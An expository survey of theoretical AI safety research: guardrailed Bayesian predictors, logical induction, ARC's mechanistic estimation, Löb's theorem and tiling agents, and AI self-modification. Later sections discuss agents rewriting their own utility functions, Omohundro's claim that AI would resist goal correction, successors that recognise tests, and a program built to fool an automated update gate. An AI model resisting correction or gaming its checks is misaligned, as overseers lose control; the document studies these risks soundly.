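The predictor estimates how likely y is, given x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a prior and a fixed set of data. Bengio and colleagues try to keep goals out of the predictor in two ways. First, they separate claims from facts in the data. If a web page asserts that the Earth is flat, they record as fact that the page made this assertion and treat the shape of the Earth as a separate unknown. The predictor should then learn to explain why people say things instead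 of imitating them. Second, they score the predictor only on how well it matches the posterior, and never on what happens after someone uses its answers.

Around the predictor sits a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm by too much. A predictor is dangerous if it causes too much harm even with the guardrail in place, which requires it to underestimate harm repeatedly. The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a predictor:

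P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If we sort all randomly initialised predictors into bands by their distance from the posterior, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each mistake had a probability of 0.01 and they were independent, the probability of making them all would be 10^(−20000). They present this figure only as an illustration and rightly do not assume independence, since a neural network's mistakes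 tend to share causes. A single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise slow manipulation, could produce all 10,000.

They argue that C should be small because nothing in training pushes the system towards harm. This is the more persuasive half of the argument, since it rules out the usual way a system learns to steer events. Neither C nor R can be computed in practice. Tests could show that R is too large by finding dangerous predictors, but they could not show that it is small.

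The guarantee also requires realizability, meaning that at least one hypothesis is a correct model of the world. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption as Solomonoff might have, by allowing descriptions of any length in words, mathematics and code. They measure danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so the predictor would miss a hazard that the data do not reveal, and the theorem would not protect against it. They also assume that a guardrail using the perfect posterior would be safe enough. The theorem does not cover misuse of an honest predictor or agents built on top of one.

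### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a predictor with no goals affects the world when people act on its forecasts. Suppose a bank will fail with probability 0.9 if the published forecast is 0.5 or more, because depositors will panic, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would both be accurate. In other cases, no published forecast would be accurate. For example, if drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is 0.5 or more, the actual chance might be 0.1 after a high forecast and 0.9 after a low one.

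A system trained to be accurate after publication would have a reason to prefer forecasts that make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues remove that incentive by training on a fixed set of data and by having the predictor treat publication as an outside intervention. It can work out what would follow from publishing any number q, but its training never rewards it for what did follow. A consistent forecast of y given x has to satisfy

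q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where Q is the predictor's answer and "do" marks the intervention. If several values of q qualify, a separate program chooses among them by an explicit rule that people can inspect, such as taking the one with the lowest predicted harm. If none qualifies, it can publish the value that comes closest.

Whether the bank fails therefore depends on the rule, not on any choice by the predictor, and whoever writes the rule is choosing between outcomes for the depositors. Bengio and colleagues accept this because they want any goals to be where people can see and check them. They also allow later predictors to learn from what happened after earlier forecasts, provided that each training run uses a fixed dataset. Each new predictor would then be learning about a world that earlier predictors had influenced.

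## How can an agent be uncertain about mathematics?

Probability theory allows an agent to be unsure whether a bank will fail, but not whether a long sum is even. The second kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty, because it concerns what follows from facts the agent already has. The most developed theory of logical uncertainty, logical induction, treats beliefs as prices in a market. A separate line of research aims to estimate what a neural network does by reasoning about its weights.

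### Where ordinary probability fails

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes someone who knows what program a computer is running but not what it will output. If the output depends on a coin toss the person did not see, they can find out only by looking at the coin, and Bayes' rule gives the right way to revise their beliefs afterwards. But the program may instead compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which the person can work out just by thinking.

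Probability theory does not allow an agent to be uncertain about the digit. By its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is 6. A mathematical truth follows from any premise, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is 6", and an agent certain of the sum must be equally certain of the digit. I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability has the same flaw. The argument is that someone whose beliefs break those laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But someone who bets at even odds on the digit can also lose for certain, to a bookmaker who has already worked it out. By this standard, it is irrational to be uncertain about any mathematical statement that can be proved or disproved.

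In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that a reasoner must consider B at least as probable as A only once it has proved that A implies B. This permits ignorance but gives no guidance on what to believe before finding the proof. Haim Gaifman had already worked out in 1964 what kind of beliefs a reasoner with unlimited time should have. Marcus Hutter and colleagues later constructed beliefs of this kind with several other attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no program could even approximate them.

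### Beliefs as prices

Logical induction weakens the Dutch book argument by limiting the bookmaker's computing power. It has three parts:

- *A deductive process* publishes a growing list of theorems, with a new batch each day. It could be a program that searches for proofs.
- *A market* sets a price between 0 and 1 for every mathematical statement each day. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 represents a probability of 75%.
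- *A trader* is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. Its running time on day n can grow only as fast as some polynomial in n, such as n³. A small change in prices must also lead to only a small change in its orders.

Some statements can never be proved or refuted, so shares in them never pay out. The theory therefore defines the value of a trader's holdings in every world that is still possible, meaning every way of labelling statements true or false that fits the theorems proved so far. Suppose the process has proved that at least one of two statements is true, but will never prove either one. A trader that buys ten shares of the first at 20 cents and ten of the second at 30 cents spends $5. Its shares are worth at least $10 in every possible world.

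If T_i is the trade on day i, including the cash spent, and W(T) is the value of T in world W, then the trader exploits the market when the set of values

W(T_1 + … + T_n), for every day n and every world W still possible on day n,

has a lower limit but no upper limit. The trader risks only a finite amount and can gain without end. A market that no efficient trader exploits is a logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, describes it as a market in which no such trader can "reliably make money".

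For example, suppose the market keeps pricing statements that particular digits of π are 7s at 0.08, and each digit is too far out for any trader to compute on the day its statement is traded. A trader can buy one share, wait until the deductive process has settled that digit, and then buy another. If one digit in ten is a 7, a thousand shares cost $80 and pay about $100, and the profit grows for as long as the price stays low. Another trader can profit in the same way by selling if the price stays above 0.1. A market that neither trader can exploit must bring its prices towards 0.1.

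This assumes that no efficient rule can pick out digits that are 7s either more or less often than one time in ten. If such a rule existed, a trader could use it, and the market's prices would have to reflect the rule instead.

### Finding the prices

The difficulty in building such a market is that the trades depend on the prices, while the prices have to anticipate the trades. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues works as follows on day n:

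1. It takes the first n traders from a list that eventually includes every efficient one. To make this list, it pairs every program with every polynomial time limit and ignores any program that overruns.
2. It scales down each trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than a fixed budget b in any world still possible. Each trader appears with every budget $1, $2, $3 and so on.
3. It adds up all the orders, giving the kth trader with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b).
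4. It searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

To show that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues move each price by the number of shares ordered, without letting it leave the range from 0 to 1:

new price = max(0, min(1, price + shares ordered))

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule like this leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader either orders nothing, buys at a price of 1 or sells at a price of 0, none of which can make a profit.

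Suppose there are only two traders and one statement, with price p. The first trader orders 2 × (0.1 − p) shares and the second orders 0.4 − p, where a negative order is a sale. The orders add up to 0.6 − 3p, which is zero at a price of 0.2, so the first trader sells 0.2 shares to the second. If only one in ten such statements is true, the second trader pays 4 cents each time for shares worth 2 cents on average. It eventually runs out of money, and the price moves to 0.1.

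The combined trader can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars, which never exceeds $1. If any one trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would get a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains, while the other traders could cost it at most $2. Its own gains would then be unlimited, which contradicts the $1 limit. Therefore, no efficient trader can exploit these prices.

Requiring orders to change gradually also deals with paradoxes. Consider a statement that is true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5, no price would satisfy them, just as no published forecast of the traffic jam in the last section could be accurate. With gradual orders, the price settles so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can predict which side of 0.5 it will be on.

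### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues derived many results from the criterion alone. In the basic proofs, they suppose that the market lacks some good property and describe a trader that would exploit the market.

The price of every statement converges to a limit. If a price kept moving from below 0.4 to above 0.5 and back, a trader could gain at least 10 cents each time by buying low and selling high. In the limit, theorems have a price of 1, contradictions have a price of 0, and all the prices obey the laws of probability, as Gaifman wanted.

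A logical inductor can learn a pattern before it can prove each instance. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. The claim that it does so on input n is quick to write down, even if checking it would take until day 2ⁿ. For all large enough n, a logical inductor gives the nth claim a probability close to 1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

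*Calibration.* Of the statements priced near 0.8, about 80% turn out to be true in the long run, provided that the percentage converges. It may not converge if the statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the statements in each block are all true or all false depending on one unpredictable digit. A price of 0.5 is right for each statement, but after a block of a billion true ones, the market will look badly calibrated because most of the statements it priced at 0.5 were true.

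*Open-mindedness.* If the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, its price stays away from 0 and 1 even in the limit. The market can therefore adopt the statement as a new axiom and continue trading.

*Trust in its own later beliefs.* Today's price for a statement is close to the market's current expectation of the later price. Conditional on the later price being above 0.95, the market's current probability for the statement is about 0.95 or more. The result allows exceptions when the statement is a paradox about the later price itself. Löb's theorem rules out similar trust for an agent that relies on formal proof, as the next section explains.

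All these results follow from one requirement, which is impressive and is the best evidence that the requirement captures something about good reasoning. But nearly all of them describe what happens eventually. A market can set absurd prices for its first million days and still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit in that time.

### What logical induction leaves out

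No logical inductor for ordinary arithmetic can come with a general guarantee of speed. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem, how long its price might take to get within a given distance of 1. One could then test any statement by waiting that long and checking its price. If the price were still too low, the statement would have no proof. This would give a general method for deciding what is provable, and no such method exists.

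The algorithm is also far too slow to use, since it finds each day's prices by trying one list of fractions after another. Garrabrant and colleagues meant it as a theoretical ideal, like Solomonoff's predictor. They suggested that a practical version might use a few simple traders in a narrow field, with approximate prices, but they did not test one.

Even an agent with unlimited computing speed would remain uncertain about some mathematics. Gaifman wanted a reasoner to become certain of a general law after seeing every example of it. Sawin and Demski showed that no computable method can do this while staying open-minded and coherent. A logical inductor can therefore become almost sure that each particular search for a contradiction in arithmetic will fail, without ever becoming sure that arithmetic has no contradictions.

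Logical induction also does not explain how to choose actions. An agent that needs to know about one conjecture cannot direct the market's computation toward it. Nor does the theory guarantee sensible answers about what would follow if something false were true. In 1993 a mathematician could explain what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Once the theorem was proved, the market would give that possibility a probability of 0, and the theory would put no useful limit on the market's probabilities for the consequences. An agent that compares actions it will not take has a similar problem, which a later section covers.

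### Estimates without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, studies the narrower problem of estimating how a neural network behaves on average over a huge range of inputs without running it on all of them. According to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Paul Christiano and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a general method exists for making such estimates by deduction. ARC calls the reasoning behind these estimates heuristic arguments. Unlike proofs, heuristic arguments can rest on plausible assumptions, and new evidence can overturn them.

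The usual method is to average the results of random inputs, but this works badly for rare events. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that labels an output catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, each of which holds one time in a million. If we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

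The estimate depends heavily on assuming that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A useful method therefore has to find the connections inside a network that make such conditions dependent.

ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that they never rely on the assumption that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose we estimate from a rough argument that a network's average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, a mechanistic method would correct the estimate only for the hundred tested inputs, giving 100/2ⁿ. To reach 1, it would need an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. This caution makes sense if a network might behave well on every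 test and badly elsewhere, but it would be foolish for most purposes.

Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives an example from number theory. To estimate how many numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, one can treat each number as a coin toss and guess half. This is a good guess, because the share provably approaches one half as the range grows. The Riemann hypothesis also implies that the even and odd cases balance about as closely as coin tosses would. However, one success in number theory is little evidence that similar guesses would work for neural networks.

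### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's programme relies on the idea that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that when an outrageous coincidence seems to happen in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that all ten digits appear equally often in π, but if 3 made up 11% of the digits, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

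Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates that never give the same output for two different inputs. Take a circuit with 3n bits of input and 3n bits of output. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a checking program V that reads a circuit along with some advice, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

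- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept the circuit;
- for 99% of random circuits, no such advice makes V accept.

If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of its inputs, the probability of property P would be

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The probability that none of them does is about 10^(−445). Some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, and the advice could include this fact. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure that can be described in short advice.

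V can accept some circuits that lack the property, so its acceptance need not be a proof. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. That equality would mean that a vast range of statements have short proofs. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Refuting one of those versions would therefore count against either the conjecture or the assumption.

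One objection is that some coincidences are just luck, and Jacob Hilton of ARC agrees. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten of them will happen for no reason. The principle is meant to apply only when coincidences are much more common than we would expect by chance. In *refuting NCP*, the blogger awestover accepts that the principle should hold for many systems that are roughly "compressible", but doubts it holds in general. Trained networks might well be compressible in this sense, so ARC's methods could work on them even if the general conjecture is false.

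The conjecture would be hard to settle. ARC thinks that even if it is true, it probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. ARC abandoned an earlier version, in which a circuit always outputs 1, because a checker could succeed by trying a few inputs, and it would revise the current version if someone found a similar trick. ARC says that a real refutation might make it change direction, but someone would first have to show that the problem went beyond the conjecture's wording.

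### Results so far

ARC also has a more practical goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. For any type of network, there should be a mechanistic method that, given a short explanation of the network's structure, does at least as well as sampling in the same amount of time. For example, if the outputs have a standard deviation of 1, sampling 10,000 of them gives a typical error of 0.01, which the method would have to match. The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The revised version requires good estimates when part of the input is set at random, so the explanation has to help with many questions.

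Early experiments looked for rare outputs in small language models with one to four layers. Hilton reported in his talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) that methods using the models' internal workings beat plain sampling, but methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output did even better. This was useful progress on estimating rare events, but not much support for the mechanistic approach in particular.

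The clearest success came in 2026, with simple networks whose weights are random. The method, cumulant propagation, begins with the known distribution of the inputs. At each layer, it estimates the averages, the variances and how several values vary together, then uses these to make the same estimates for the next layer. For example, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with 0, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The method can use this fact without running the network.

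Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that for a network with n neurons in each layer and target error ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best mechanistic method takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof covers networks of fixed depth and target errors that shrink quickly enough as the network gets wider. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, and in some cases matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

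It did even better on rare events. With roughly the computation needed for N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. If N were a million, such an event would happen once in 100 million runs, so a million samples would have only about a 1% chance of containing one.

These figures count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method was often slower than sampling, because ARC had made little effort to optimise it for real hardware. It also works less well on deeper networks. A commenter on *ARC progress update* pointed out that many of the series involved never formally converge, which becomes a problem when the target error is very small. ARC has since opened the problem to others, offering at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026).

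The main limitation is that a network with random weights does nothing useful. Training creates complicated relationships between neurons, and the method ignores many of these because they hardly matter in a random network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects to need advice about which relationships are important, and a separate program would update this advice throughout training. By late 2025 ARC had made progress on networks with a single very wide hidden layer where only the last layer is trained, but had not solved even that case. ARC admits in its 2026 overview that, when it comes to finding structure and using it in an estimate, its researchers do not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". It also admits that they have no clear definition of "mechanistic".

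Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying them would reveal no more than testing the network. ARC proposes to watch all of training and record structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. This would not help with a finished network from another developer, unless that developer had kept such a record.

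## Can an agent trust its own reasoning, or a successor's?

An agent that rewrites itself, or builds a better agent to replace it, has to decide whether to trust the new agent before seeing what it does. It cannot work out all of the new agent's reasoning in advance; if it could, it would not need the new agent. Similarly, someone who could predict all of a chess program's moves would already play as well as the program. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, calls this problem Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

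*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, October 2026) describes a common arrangement in which an AI system proposes changes to its own code, prompts or weights, and an automated check determines whether they take effect. A theorem of mathematical logic poses a problem for an agent that requires proof that the new version will behave well, though such a proof would seem to be the safest check.

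### Löb's theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb proved the more general result that such a system can prove □P → P ("if P is provable, it is true") only if it already proves P. Here □P means "the system can prove P".

This is surprising, because anyone who trusts a system would accept □P → P for every P, including statements that the system cannot prove. Löb's theorem implies that the system itself can prove □P → P only when it can already prove P.

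The proof uses three facts about provability:

- *Fact A.* If the system proves P, it also proves □P, because it can check its own proofs.
- *Fact B.* The system proves that if P → Q and P are both provable, so is Q.
- *Fact C.* The system proves □P → □□P, which is its own version of fact A.

It also needs a sentence L that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". We can write such a sentence in arithmetic using Gödel's methods, so the system proves that L is equivalent to □L → P.

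Now suppose that the system proves □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then □L → P is provable too, because it is equivalent to L (facts A and B).
2. By fact C, □L is also provable.
3. Putting these together, P is provable (fact B). So □L → □P.
4. Since □P → P, it follows that □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L.
6. By fact A it proves □L, and with step 4 it proves P.

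Gödel's theorem is the case where P is "0 = 1". Here □P → P means that the system will never prove 0 = 1, so a system that proved □P → P would also prove 0 = 1.

The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the usual logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, satisfy the same three conditions. These logics become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this.

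### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, showed what the theorem means for an agent that acts only on proof. Suppose a program runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only after proving, in a formal system T, that opening it is safe. The program has designed a faster successor that will follow the same rule and use the same system. To approve the successor, it would like to argue:

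- The successor will open valve 7 only if T proves that opening valve 7 is safe.
- Whatever T proves is true.
- Therefore, if the successor opens valve 7, that is safe.

The middle step is □P → P. By Löb's theorem, the program can prove this step for valve 7 only if it can already prove that opening valve 7 is safe. It would have to check each of the successor's actions itself, so the successor would contribute nothing. Adding the middle step to T as an axiom about T itself would make T inconsistent. T would then prove that every action is safe, including those that would blow up the plant.

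Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, stresses that delegating to another agent requires vouching for every judgement it might make, whereas approving a single action does not. A machine that edits its own source code has the same difficulty, because it cannot confirm that it reasons correctly now, let alone that it will after the edit.

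Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call an agent "tiling" if it can approve successors like itself, because the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. They found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but did not consider the underlying puzzle solved.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest workaround is to give each successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄. After five handovers, the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor. Starting at T₁₀₀ only postpones this, since an agent that made one small repair to itself every day would reach T₀ after 100 days. Each generation also trusts less mathematics than the one before, which is odd when the purpose was to make it more capable.

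Weaver reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed endless sequences of agents, each able to justify activating the next, without letting their powers of proof fall below a fixed level. But such endless trust can lead to what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. It could press the button today, or leave the job to tomorrow's agent, which will act only on a proof that somebody will press it. Today's agent trusts any such proof, so it leaves the job. Every later agent does the same, so nobody ever presses the button, even though each agent has a proof that somebody will.

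*Parametric polymorphism*, another of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's methods, lets every generation use the same system. It adds a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom for each statement P(κ):

if κ > 0 and the system proves P(κ), then P(κ − 1) is true.

Suppose that each program running the chemical plant acts only after proving that the plant will stay safe for the next κ steps. The current program spends one step installing its successor and checks directly that this step is safe. The successor will act only on a proof of safety for κ steps, and the axiom lets the current program trust such a proof for κ − 1 of them. Adding the step it checked gives the κ safe steps it had to prove. The successor can later approve its own successor in the same way. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the axiom gives P(κ − 1) and not P(κ).

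This works for the goal of keeping a plant safe because safety for κ − 1 steps is a slightly weaker claim than safety for κ steps. It does not work for the goal of eventually pressing a button, which is no easier when κ is smaller. The agent also never learns how large κ is. An outside observer can show that the guarantee holds for any number of steps, but the agent cannot prove that the plant will be safe for the next thousand steps.

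The agent must also be able to prove things about its surroundings. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014), agents that rely on proof can approve successors like themselves in worlds with a specific causal structure, but a real chemical plant would not come with a description of its causal structure.

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a related method in the proof assistant HOL4, which is software that checks every step of a proof. Their version could infer P from "P is provable" if the user assumed that certain enormous infinite sets exist, which the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove. Repeated handovers required an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions. Logicians often make assumptions of this kind, so a mathematician gives up little by accepting them. But the system dealt only with statements that somebody could write in formal logic and prove.

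### Probabilities in place of proof

Other researchers have tried to replace certainty with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues studied a reasoner that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Alfred Tarski had proved that a formal language cannot define its own truth, because it could then express "this sentence is false". Christiano and colleagues proved that a reasoner can come very close to describing its own probabilities correctly if it never knows them exactly. Whenever its probability for a statement lies strictly between two fractions a and b, it is certain that the probability lies between them.

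The sentence G, "the probability of G is below 0.5", is much like the paradox about market prices in the previous section. The reasoner has to give G a probability of exactly 0.5, and it cannot tell whether that probability is slightly below 0.5. But no computer could carry out this kind of reasoning in practice.

Logical inductors, the market-based reasoners of the previous section, are at least computable, and they come to trust their own later beliefs except about paradoxes like G. *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024) reports that Sam Eisenstat turned this into a limited tiling result for agents that make decisions with a logical inductor. The agent eventually learns not to prefer other sequences of actions to its own, but only over a fixed number of steps. Like most results about logical inductors, this one doesn't show how long the learning might take.

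Demski has since given up on the approach through Löb's theorem. He argues that it makes more sense to maximise expected value than to demand a logical proof of safety for every action. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. The proof above chains implications together, and when the premises are only probable, the conclusion can be less probable than any of them. An agent that gives both P and P → Q a probability of 0.9 may give Q only 0.8.

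However, the absence of an obstacle does not show that such agents trust themselves. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) set out to prove that they do. They count an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to change what its later self will do, given the chance. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which the next section explains. Roughly, such an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned anything. This makes it a natural candidate for self-trust, since an agent that expects to disagree with its later choices has a reason to rewrite itself.

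In the simplest case, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is "fair", meaning that payoffs depend only on the agent's behaviour, not on how it thinks. Then for every policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting and has the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. This is true but not very informative, because an agent that chooses everything at the start leaves no decisions to a later self that it would need to trust.

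An agent that makes one decision at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, and forgets the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability 0.2 to its other press being green, pressing green has an expected value of $2 and pressing red has an expected value of $4. It therefore presses red both times and gets $5, but it would have got $10 if it had rewritten its rule to always press green.

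Demski and colleagues' main theorem sets such cases aside and covers an agent that knows its later self will follow the same decision rule, but not what that self will choose. It never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if two further conditions hold:

- Each rewrite changes only one other choice, and cannot force more rewriting.
- The agent expects its later self's choice to turn out at least as well as the best choice it can identify now.

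The argument depends heavily on the last condition. Suppose an agent must treat a patient next week and currently estimates that the best treatment is worth 80. If it expects its later self to achieve only 75, because that self might misjudge the case, it does better to fix the treatment now. The condition rules this out by requiring the agent to expect at least 80 from its later self. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They concede that requiring such knowledge almost defeats the purpose, which was to trust an agent without being able to predict it.

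*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up paper, relaxes the condition. If the agent expects its later self to fall short by at most ε, then it prefers rewriting itself to staying unchanged by a margin of at most ε, and for an agent that learns in the right way, the average shortfall goes to zero. But the average can go to zero even if the agent keeps making serious mistakes. An agent that blundered in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would blunder 10 times in the first 100 rounds and only 1,000 times in the first million. One of those blunders might be a rewrite that it could not undo. Demski and colleagues had already noted that an agent cannot learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never finishes observing the consequences.

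According to Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), his next paper, *Communication & Trust*, also drops the assumption that rewriting always works as planned. The paper gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is closer to how a program runs on a real computer, where almost anything might damage the disk.

Demski hopes that the same mathematics will show when people can trust machines. He proposed a research project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, that represents human scientific and philosophical progress by one logical inductor and AI progress by another. The aim is to determine when one should trust the other. He considers tiling perhaps the best motivated approach to theoretical AI safety. In 2024 he knew of nobody else still working on it, and he thought its results were far from offering practical advice that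 wasn't already obvious.

### Would an agent keep its goals?

Everitt, Filan and colleagues found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that an agent that reasons perfectly may still decide to change its goals, depending on how it evaluates the future.

Suppose a cleaning robot can earn 8 by cleaning the house. It could instead rewrite its utility function so that every outcome scores 10. It would then have no reason to clean, and by its present utility function a dirty house is worth 0. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent:

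- A *hedonistic* agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time. Rewriting is worth 10 and cleaning is worth 8, so it rewrites.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function but overlooks the effect of rewriting on its later behaviour. It expects to go on cleaning either way, so both options are worth 8 and it might choose either.
- A *realistic* agent scores the future by its present utility function and foresees that it would stop cleaning. Rewriting is worth 0, so it leaves its utility function alone.

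For a realistic agent, the option of rewriting itself is harmless, and its designers do not need to punish it for doing so. This result assumes that the agent's beliefs and utilities do not depend on the modifications themselves, so it does not cover a robot that values having a particular utility function for its own sake.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that rewrites itself only when the change is a strict improvement. It assumed that nothing in the environment could read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent discounted later rewards at a constant rate. The second assumption matters because under other ways of discounting, an agent's preferences can change as time passes. Today it might prefer 11 units of reward in two days to 10 tomorrow, while knowing that tomorrow it will prefer 10 immediately to 11 a day later.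 It would then have a reason to rewrite the preferences it will have tomorrow.

Both results concern agents that always choose the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows that self-modification can do great harm when an agent sometimes chooses badly. One bad modification can produce an agent that makes worse modifications, and the damage may grow exponentially.

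Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would try to stop anyone from changing their utility functions. Such a system would resist even people who had found a mistake in its goals, so a proof that an agent will keep its goals is reassuring only if there are other grounds for believing those goals are good.

### Trust based on testing

Engineers test whether a new model is better than the old one instead of proving it, and real AI systems do not prove that their actions are safe. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* made this objection to the work on Löb's theorem in 2014. He argued that AI had succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, and that a proof about the outside world is no more reliable than a statistical calculation, because both depend on assumed probabilities, including the probability that the agent's memory is accurate.

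This is a strong objection to building agents that act only on proof, and Demski largely concedes it by moving to expected value. But it does not settle the question of trust. A test shows how a successor behaved on the test, and someone still has to judge whether it will behave the same way with more power, or in situations the testers did not anticipate. That is harder to judge if the successor can recognise a test.

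Testing also has provable limits. Moser and colleagues prove that an automated gate that always either accepts or rejects a proposed update cannot accept every real improvement and nothing else. For any such gate, one can write a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Making the gate's decisions partly random does not help. Hiding the gate's code makes such a program harder to write, but the program still exists.

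As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, this is close to Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, and concerns the worst case. A time limit removes the paradox. If a program must finish within a minute, it doesn't have time to run the whole gate inside itself, and the gate can test every candidate on a finite list. The gate's verdicts are then correct, but only about performance within a minute.

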